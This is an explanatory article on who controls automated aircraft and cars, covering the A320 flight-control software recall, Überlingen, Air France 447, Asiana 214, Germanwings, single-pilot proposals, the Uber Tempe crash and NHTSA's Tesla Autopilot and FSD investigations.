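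The pitch-down probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other, and it lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from BEA, the French air accident investigators. So one computer had probably moved the elevators wrongly, and another had corrected the error.

Airbus traced the problem to a recent version of the ELAC software, L104. In a statement on 28 November, Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. SIDC's *Single event upset*, from a Belgian space-weather centre, disputes part of that explanation because no burst of high-energy solar particles was under way in late October. Most of the experts it describes think a cosmic ray from deeper in space was more likely. Either kind of particle can change a 0 to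 a 1 in a computer's memory.

The fault was more dangerous than the small loss of height suggests. In the worst case, it could have moved the elevators far enough to overload the aircraft's structure, according to *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In November, EASA had ordered airlines to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

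The fault potentially affected around 6,000 aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 US-registered aircraft, but the agency estimated that only about 550 might need the repair, at three hours' work each. On most newer aircraft, the repair undid a recent software update, while some older ones needed different hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the modification (Airbus, 2025). EASA's directive of July 2026 still bans the faulty version but lets airlines install approved later ones.

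The NTSB has treated the software only as a possible contributing factor, so the cause isn't settled. The recall still shows that the people with the most control over this kind of fault were on the ground. No pilot could have spotted the weakness before the flight, but regulators could stop thousands of aircraft from carrying passengers until mechanics had changed the software.

Neither pilots nor computers can control a fly-by-wire aircraft if its control surfaces have no power. On 4 August 2026, an Air India A320neo dropped nearly 300 feet on its way from Phuket to Delhi, and about 20 people were hurt. Preliminary Airbus findings, reported in Outlook Business' *Airbus Probe Finds System Faults Behind Air India's Mid-Flight Altitude Drop* (2026), indicate that all three hydraulic systems lost pressure within about a second. The co-pilot pushed the stick fully forward, but the control surfaces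 didn't respond until pressure returned, about four seconds after the failure. Indian investigators are still examining the case.

### Überlingen

The pilots of Qantas 72 and the two MAX flights would have done better without the computer's commands. But one crew flying above the German town of Überlingen on the night of 1 July 2002 would have survived if it had followed a computer's instruction.

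A Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, most of them children, was on course to hit a DHL cargo plane carrying two pilots. Both aircraft had the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects other aircraft by their radio transponders. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals, then instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

The Swiss controller responsible for both aircraft was covering two workstations alone, and engineers had switched off some of his equipment for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the DHL crew to descend. The controller couldn't see either TCAS instruction and repeated his own. The Russian pilots followed the controller's instruction and the DHL pilots followed TCAS, so both aircraft were descending when they collided, killing all 71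 people on board.

The Russian crew's mistake was understandable. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and Russian pilots were used to treating the controller's instructions as decisive. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. Japan had asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, to look into the problem, but it hadn't yet changed the rules.

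In November 2003 ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who learns of a TCAS instruction must stop directing that aircraft until the crew report that the conflict is over. Pilots still make the manoeuvre on most airliners, although Airbus has since developed an autopilot that can make it for them.

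TCAS gets priority over the controller partly because it has more recent information, but mostly because it coordinates the two crews. A pilot who uses his own judgement may choose a sensible direction and still hit an aircraft whose pilot has chosen the same one. The rule works only if both crews follow it, so it leaves them little discretion.

TCAS gives no climb or descend instructions near the ground, where a descent could be as dangerous as a collision. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided at low altitude near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. About 20 seconds earlier, the airliner's crew had received a warning of nearby traffic, but no instruction on how to avoid it.

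### A fighter that pulls up by itself

Some American fighter jets have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which takes control without waiting for the pilot to respond if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or become so absorbed in a target that they don't notice how low they are.

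The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground, and continually calculates whether an automatic pull-up would still clear it. Host writes in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the system first prompts the pilot to act. When the margin is almost gone, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, says this recovery starts "at the last instant". The system then returns control to the pilot, according to Host, and Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it.

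The system is acceptable to pilots who fly low on purpose because it acts late. If it acted ten seconds earlier, it would interrupt manoeuvres they were about to finish safely, giving them a reason to switch it off. The designers put avoiding harm and not getting in the pilot's way ahead of preventing collisions.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, up from Defence Blog's count of 10 pilots and nine aircraft. The laboratory is judging its own product, and nobody can be sure that each pilot would have died. But because the system acts so late, an unconscious pilot would have had almost no chance of recovering in time. In a recording the Air Force released, a student in an F-16 blacked out during a turn and dived towards the Arizona desert while his instructor shouted at him to pull up.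 The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive before the student recovered.

Airliners have a system that warns the crew to pull up when they are in danger of hitting terrain, but it normally leaves the maneuver to the pilots. Envelope protection keeps the aircraft from stalling or breaking up, but doesn't stop it from flying into the ground. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and used the autopilot to fly an A320 into a mountain, killing 150 people, without exceeding any of the aircraft's limits. An automatic pull-up might have prevented the crash. Such a system would need to be extremely reliable, though, because airliners approach the ground on every flight and a false activation during a landing could itself cause a crash.

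### Accident rates by generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) provides the most favourable figures for automation. It sorts Western-built passenger and cargo jets into four generations. The rates for the third and fourth generations are averages for the ten years to 2025. Few first- and second-generation jets still fly, so the table gives the last ten-year average that Airbus calculated for each of those generations.

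| Generation | Main technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft destroyed or written off per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| Second, from 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| Third, from 1980 | Electronic displays, better navigation and terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Fourth, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 | 0.10 |

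Airbus has an interest in this comparison, because its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. The company also credits regulation, training and safety culture. These all improved over the same decades, so the fall from 2.45 to 0.04 can't be attributed to the computers alone.

Comparing the third and fourth generations over the same ten years removes only some of that problem, because third-generation aircraft are older on average and different airlines may fly them. The figures for written-off aircraft are also biased, since an old aircraft is worth less and less damage makes it too expensive to repair.

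Some of the choices behind the figures also favour the fourth generation. Airbus reasonably puts the 737 MAX in the third, because it lacks full fly-by-wire, but this means that two disasters involving faulty automation count against the less automated aircraft. The figures also leave out the Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025 after losing engine thrust, killing 260 people, because investigators haven't settled the cause. But these choices don't explain the gap. Each generation made well over 100 million flights in the decade, so moving both MAX crashes to the fourth generation and adding the 787 would raise the fourth generation's fatal accident rate by roughly 0.02 per million flights, to about half that of the third.

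The best evidence for envelope protection itself comes from accidents in which the crew lose control in flight, the kind it was meant to prevent. Airbus' *Accident Rates* gives a fatal rate for such accidents that is 91 per cent lower in the fourth generation than in the third, and lists none in the fourth generation in the past decade. That decade begins after the loss of Air France 447. The 91 per cent figure compares averages over each generation's whole life, so the third generation's average includes the less safe 1980s. Even so, the rate of accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway fell by only 60 per cent on the same measure.

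The figures don't show whether hard or soft limits work better, because Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787, whose pilots can exceed the limits, in the same generation as its own aircraft, whose pilots normally can't.

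## Can pilots take over when automation hands back control?

An airliner's autopilot disconnects when it loses the measurements it needs, so pilots often have to take over with little warning and poor information. The crew of Air France flight 447 had to do this in 2009, at night over the Atlantic. In less than a minute they flew a controllable aircraft to the edge of a stall, and they never recovered.

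### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May with 216 passengers and 12 crew. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one at the controls had 2,936 flying hours, and the other had more than twice as many. Ten minutes later, in cloud at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the controls switched to alternate law, in which the software no longer prevents a stall.

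Search teams took nearly two years to recover the flight recorders from the seabed. The French investigation agency, the BEA, used them to reconstruct what had happened.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The aircraft rolls right, and the co-pilot takes over and pulls the nose up; within seconds the stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 s | His colleague says "we've lost the speeds", and soon tells him several times to descend |
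| 31 s | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds; the co-pilot applies full power and raises the nose |
| Just over 1 min | The aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet |
| 1 min 32 s | The other co-pilot takes the controls, and the first takes them back almost at once |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; the stall warning soon stops, although the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
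| About 2 min 12 s | The co-pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again |
| 4 min 12 s | Ground-proximity warnings begin |
| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end; all 228 people on board die |

The most damaging mistake was the co-pilot's abrupt pull on the stick. The aircraft climbed at as much as 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed as it gained height. In alternate law an A330 stays nearly level if the pilot makes no pitch input, and the procedure for lost airspeed readings is to set a known pitch and engine power. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61, so a crew that followed the procedure would soon have had correct readings again.

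BEA thought the co-pilot's first startled pull on the controls was understandable but could not establish why he kept the nose up. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, acting on his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, or afraid that they were flying too fast. His colleague noticed the climb and told him to go down. BEA judged this sufficient for the moment, but the colleague then went back to diagnosing the fault and calling the captain.

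The displays gave the pilots little help. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed but displayed no message about it, only a list of consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The flight director, a pair of green bars that guides the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back several times, and at one point indicated a climb. No instrument showed the angle of attack, and neither pilot could easily see what the other was doing with his sidestick.

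The stall warning was misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, so the warning stopped while the plane was still stalled. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose again.

Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or handling a loss of airspeed readings at high altitude. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, when they knew a stall was coming. Their last exercise with unreliable airspeed, a few months before the accident, hadn't included the many fault messages that appeared that night. The co-pilot who was flying may also have shared a common belief that an Airbus can't stall. That belief depends on the plane's envelope protection, which he no longer had.

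BEA compared the flight with earlier cases in which crews lost their airspeed readings in cruise. None of those crews carried out the emergency manoeuvre for that failure, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. The weaknesses in training and displays therefore extended well beyond one crew. But the other crews stayed close to their intended flight path, so training and displays alone can't explain the long climb.

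The aircraft's safety assessment had rated a total loss of airspeed readings as "major", the same grade that Boeing gave an unwanted MCAS movement on the 737 MAX. Both ratings were based on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly. BEA objected that a crew who no longer understand the situation may fail both to control the aircraft and to find the right procedure. After the accident, EASA's test pilots tried the failure in a simulator and confirmed the "major" rating. They presumably knew the failure was coming, so the test is weak evidence of how pilots would respond when surprised.

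### A throttle that was not working

The pilots of Asiana flight 214 had taken over some of the automation's work without realising it. On 6 July 2013, a pilot new to the Boeing 777 was flying the approach to San Francisco. He selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back by hand. This put the automatic throttle into a mode that doesn't maintain speed.

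The Asiana pilot told investigators he thought the automatic throttle was "always working", according to Jacobsen, in *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. The aircraft came in too low and too slow, and the crew understood the problem only seconds before the plane hit a seawall. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The crew should have been watching the airspeed. But the NTSB also criticised Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for describing these systems inadequately, which made pilots more likely to mistake the mode. The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems that they did not fully understand" (GBH, *Too Much Technology, Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash*, 2014). More practice at flying by hand might have helped this pilot, but he also needed to know that he was already flying partly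 by hand.

### Which skills fade?

Long-haul pilots can log many hours without much practice. The more experienced co-pilot on flight 447 had flown 204 hours in the previous six months but had made only nine landings and 11 take-offs. He had flown the outward trip to Rio to meet the minimum for keeping his qualification. An internal Air France safety report cited by BEA found that long-haul pilots' handling was sometimes poor.

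*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known test of which skills such pilots retain. The researchers put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator for about five hours. Each flew arrivals, approaches and aborted landings with different amounts of automation. The pilots also had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it. Finally, the researchers introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified them.

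Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with the autopilot and flight director both off, but most could still scan the instruments and steer accurately. When they flew approaches by hand without the flight director, they kept within 300 feet of every assigned altitude and missed three of 48 assigned speeds by more than ten knots. They controlled speed less well in aborted landings, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

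The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. Fifteen could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but seven misjudged the point where they should abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one completed the whole exercise without a significant navigation error. When one altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but the five who never checked the other altimeters all strayed from their altitude.

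For the last fault, the experimenters blocked the system that measures airspeed, causing a failure similar to the one on flight 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots worked out what was wrong, but 15 also slowed until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Unlike the Air France co-pilot, 14 lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five also added power. These pilots were in a simulator and expected to be tested, so their better response doesn't show what they would have done on flight 447.

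These results resemble those of a 1971 study in which pilots who hadn't flown for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but forgot procedures. Casner and colleagues suspected that automation has a similar effect when pilots stop following what it is doing. They asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the flight management computer on, compared with 5 per cent without it. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56).

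The study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Weaker pilots might also daydream more for reasons unrelated to automation. Casner and colleagues didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had flown simpler aircraft, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. The study is better evidence about which skills need practice. If an airline only makes its pilots fly more approaches by hand, they will mostly practice the skills that last best.

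### Practising surprise

In the summer of 2009, Air France added a simulator session on lost airspeed readings in cruise, flying in alternate law at high altitude, and the approach to a stall. It also changed its rules so that the captain names a relief pilot, who sits in the left-hand seat and leaves the flying to the other co-pilot. Airbus told airlines to practise similar exercises.

BEA wanted regulators to go further and require training that surprises pilots. In an ordinary session, pilots more or less know which failures are coming, so they can practise the response but not the confusion before it. Since 2019, American rules have required airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls, and new European airline pilots have had to practise recovering from unusual attitudes in a real aeroplane.

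It's hard to say how much this has helped. In December 2014 an AirAsia A320 lost its autopilot and stall protection over the Java Sea, and the co-pilot pulled it into a stall. The crew never recovered, and all 162 people on board died. No fourth-generation airliner had a fatal loss of control in the ten years to 2025. But airlines also replaced the type of pitot probe that had iced up on flight 447, so fewer crews may have faced the same problem.

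Casner and colleagues found that pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better with the simulated faults than those who didn't. This is weak evidence against training in general, since only seven pilots reported such practice and it may have covered only a few familiar failures. But it does suggest that airlines should test whether a new exercise works. In-flight inspections are unlikely to show whether it does, because French officials inspected only about one in 4,000 Air France flights, and the crews knew what inspectors wanted to see.

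### One pilot in the cruise

Flight 447 had a third pilot because the trip would take 12 hours and 45 minutes, and Air France limited a two-pilot crew to ten hours on duty. With three, one could rest while two stayed in the cockpit. Under a proposal called extended minimum crew operations, two pilots would handle the busy parts of the flight together but take turns alone during the cruise. Airlines could then fly some long routes with fewer pilots. Another proposal, single-pilot operations, goes further and would leave one pilot in charge for the whole flight.

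EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, Goytia reported in January 2025 in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. In June, EASA published *eMCO-SiPO D-9 Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025), by the Dutch and German aerospace researchers Rutten, Zon and Roelen. The research project examined whether one pilot could be as safe as two in present-day cockpits. It concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025).

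The researchers worried that a lone pilot might fall ill or become drowsy, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. Today's cockpit technology couldn't adequately reduce these risks, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). The headline slightly overstates the finding, because failing to show that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

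The burden of proof still reasonably falls on supporters of smaller crews, because a serious problem could go unnoticed for years in a trial on real flights. The newest generation of airliners has about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights. If flying with one pilot during cruise were ten times as dangerous, airlines could complete a million such flights and still have about a two in three chance of no fatal accident.

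Flight 447 offers evidence both for and against smaller cockpit crews. The captain had left only about ten minutes earlier to rest just behind the cockpit, but by the time he got back the aircraft had stalled, and he couldn't work out what had happened. A pilot woken from sleep would probably do no better. Supporters of smaller crews could reply that having a second pilot in the cockpit hadn't prevented the stall either. But a pilot alone would have had nobody to tell him to descend, whereas on Flight 447 the second pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague to go down, and the nose came down for a while.

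Before EASA reconsiders letting one pilot fly alone during cruise, it wants cockpits that can help manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. The agency doesn't expect single-pilot operations within the next decade.

FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* describes how Airbus flew an A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while two pilots kept their hands near the controls. In response to the EASA report, Airbus said flying would need "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command" for the foreseeable future, but it didn't say how many pilots should be in the cockpit.

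Pilots' unions want two pilots in the cockpit at all times. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the UN's aviation agency that automation can support two pilots but can't replace one of them without compromising safety. The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, called EASA's study a "reality check" but warned that the motives for cutting crews remained. The unions have jobs to protect, but EASA's researchers, who have no such interest, agree with them on the main risks.

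### The pilot behind the locked door

A second pilot also offers some protection against a colleague who means to crash. On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit during the cruise. Twenty-nine seconds later the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, according to BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016). The cockpit buzzer sounded about four minutes after the captain left, and a minute later someone began knocking on the door. Lubitz didn't answer, and the A320 flew into a mountain in the French Alps.

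After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines strengthened their cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. Code7700's *Case Study Germanwings 4U9525* explains how the lock worked. If the pilots seemed to be unconscious, the cabin crew could enter an emergency code, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds and then unlocked the door for five seconds. But a pilot inside could use those 15 seconds to flip a switch and keep the door locked. The designers had allowed for an incapacitated pilot and for an attacker outside, but the lock gave the captain and cabin crew no way in if the attacker was the pilot inside.

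BEA recommended no change to the cockpit door, arguing that no system could protect against threats from both sides, according to Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016). A code that always worked from outside would have saved the passengers of flight 9525, but a hijacker could force a flight attendant to reveal it. BEA concentrated instead on medical checks, because Lubitz had kept flying while suffering from depression.

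EASA recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, and many European airlines adopted the rule. When one pilot left to use the toilet, a flight attendant usually came into the cockpit. This rule is weaker than the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, because the remaining pilot could still set a fatal descent alone. But the attendant could raise the alarm and perhaps open the door for the other pilot.

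Germany's pilots' union said the rule's risks outweighed any security benefit, according to The National's *Germanwings probe seeks clearer rules on pilots' mental health*. One plausible risk is that each time people swap places, the secure door opens and another person comes close to the controls. BEA didn't endorse the rule either. In 2016 EASA let airlines assess the risks and decide for themselves whether to keep the rule, and Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped it the following year.

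Leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise would make this problem worse. Lubitz had to wait for the captain to leave, whereas a pilot on a reduced crew would be alone for hours on every long flight. Medical checks and a better cockpit door might reduce the danger, but there would be no second pilot in the cockpit to intervene.

### The aircraft that landed itself

In some light aircraft, Garmin's Autoland system can take over from the pilots, fly to a runway and land without human help. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and on some aircraft it also activates automatically. It had been on the market since 2019 but was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, according to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025).

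Two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air from Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers. As they climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure, and they put on their oxygen masks. The low pressure triggered an automatic descent, and then Autoland engaged and landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

Early reports said the pilot had been incapacitated, as the system's automated messages had indicated. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said both pilots were fit and had deliberately left Autoland in control, which it called a "conservative judgment". This explanation comes from the pilots' employer, not an official investigation, but it makes sense. Lack of oxygen can confuse pilots without their noticing, so a crew that has just lost cabin pressure has good reason not to rely entirely on its own judgement.

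The pilots were on the loop, supervising the system and able to override it, and unlike the crew of flight 447, they had time to think about whether to take over. One successful landing can't show how reliable Autoland is, and this one didn't test what would happen with nobody fit to intervene.

A similar system for airliners might deal with one of EASA's main worries, a lone pilot who falls ill. It wouldn't necessarily help when the sensors fail, since it needs good measurements too. It also wouldn't stop a pilot like Lubitz if he could switch it off. Engineers could build one that the pilot can't cancel, but if it activated by mistake, the crew would be as helpless as the pilots of Qantas 72 were at first.

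## Who is driving a car that steers itself but must be watched?

Airline pilots train to take over from automation, and a second pilot is usually there to notice a mistake. The driver of a car that steers itself may have had no training and is often the only person watching. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of automation by who must watch the road and who must respond when the system fails.

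| Level | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Warnings and emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver | Driver | Cruise control that keeps its distance, or steering help, but not both |
| 2 | Driver | Driver | Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | System | Driver, after a takeover request | A car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams |
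| 4 | System | System | A driverless taxi within its service area |
| 5 | System | System | A car that can drive itself anywhere a person could; none exists |

The levels describe how the work of driving is divided between the person and the car, not how capable the car is. A Level 2 car may be able to cross a city, while a Level 3 car may only be able to follow other vehicles slowly along a motorway.

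At Level 2 the person behind the wheel is legally still the driver and, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), "must remain fully and continuously engaged". But Level 2 removes most of what keeps a driver engaged. In an ordinary car, drivers have to watch the road because they soon drift out of the lane if they don't. In a Level 2 car, a driver can look away for ten seconds and usually nothing happens, so looking away again seems safe.

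A Level 3 driver may look away, so the car needs a way to call the driver back. It does this with a takeover request, usually a sound and a dashboard message, and it has to keep driving until the driver responds.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's software was doing all the driving, but an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and step in, the same job a Level 2 driver has. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's records.

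| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane |
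| 1.5 | She is an unknown object again, partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle again, fully in the car's path, and steering around her is no longer possible; the software holds off braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

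The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed how it classified her, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new object. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

The engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing, so in an emergency the software waited one second before braking. This gave it time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but it didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After that, the software braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

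The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off. Uber's radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British track test also found that the standard car would avoid a dummy or hit it much more slowly.

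That left the operator as the main safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without consequence. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

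The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Prosecutors later charged her but not the company.

Uber had made her job harder a few months earlier, in autumn 2017. Its test cars used to carry two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. The company gave both tasks to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. The real number was probably higher, and Uber should have realised that the problem went beyond one careless employee.

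When Uber resumed testing that December, it put a second person back in the car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### What Autopilot's drivers were doing

Uber paid its operator to watch the road, and Tesla expects its customers to do the same when they use Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. An attentive driver could have seen those scenes about eight seconds ahead on average, according to NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*. Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average, far too late for a driver who had been relying on it to react.

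NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not fully in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. These included all 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. In another 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road.

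The other 111 crashes happened after drivers accidentally turned off the automatic steering. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, the automatic steering switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. The pilot of Asiana 214 had a similar problem with his automatic throttle.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) has the best evidence of what drivers were doing. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 where it was visible for more than ten. Among 135 crashes with records of the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers didn't brake or braked only in the last second. NHTSA found that drivers crashed while passing Tesla's checks on their attention.

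These figures can't show how often Autopilot drivers stop paying attention, because those who noticed a hazard in time didn't crash. They also don't show whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents. Tesla mostly receives data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police record. Tesla's published crash rates have the same gap.

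NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems. Most of those it tested let a driver adjust the steering and then resumed assisting, but Autopilot resisted the adjustment and then switched its steering off. This gave drivers a reason not to adjust the steering. NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining such a permissive system with weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

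In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to update their software. The update made some warnings larger, checked drivers more closely in some situations and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings. By April 2024, NHTSA had doubts about the update and opened a new inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars. That number means little unless we know how far those cars had travelled. The test results are more worrying, because with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's staff found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update. Tesla also added a setting that turned off cruise control along with the steering, so that drivers would notice, but owners of recalled cars had to switch it on themselves.

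### Full Self-Driving in 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can also turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights, but it is still a Level 2 system. The driver therefore has more kinds of mistakes to catch, even though the car seems to need less help.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded an inquiry into FSD in poor visibility to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters. FSD relies on cameras, and NHTSA is concerned that the system may not recognise when glare or dust has impaired them, or may warn the driver only just before a crash. The file NHTSA closed when it upgraded the inquiry lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

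Tesla's analysis suggested a newer version of the warning system might have affected three of the crashes, according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA (2026) says its new analysis will assess whether drivers get "sufficient time to respond". NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows the agency was still asking Tesla for data in July.

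A second inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that broke traffic laws with FSD on, such as by running red lights or changing lanes into oncoming traffic. It initially covered 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a repost of a story by China's Xinhua news agency, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Even an attentive driver has difficulty preventing the car from running a red light, because the driver expects it to stop, and by the time it is clear that it won't, it may be too late to brake.

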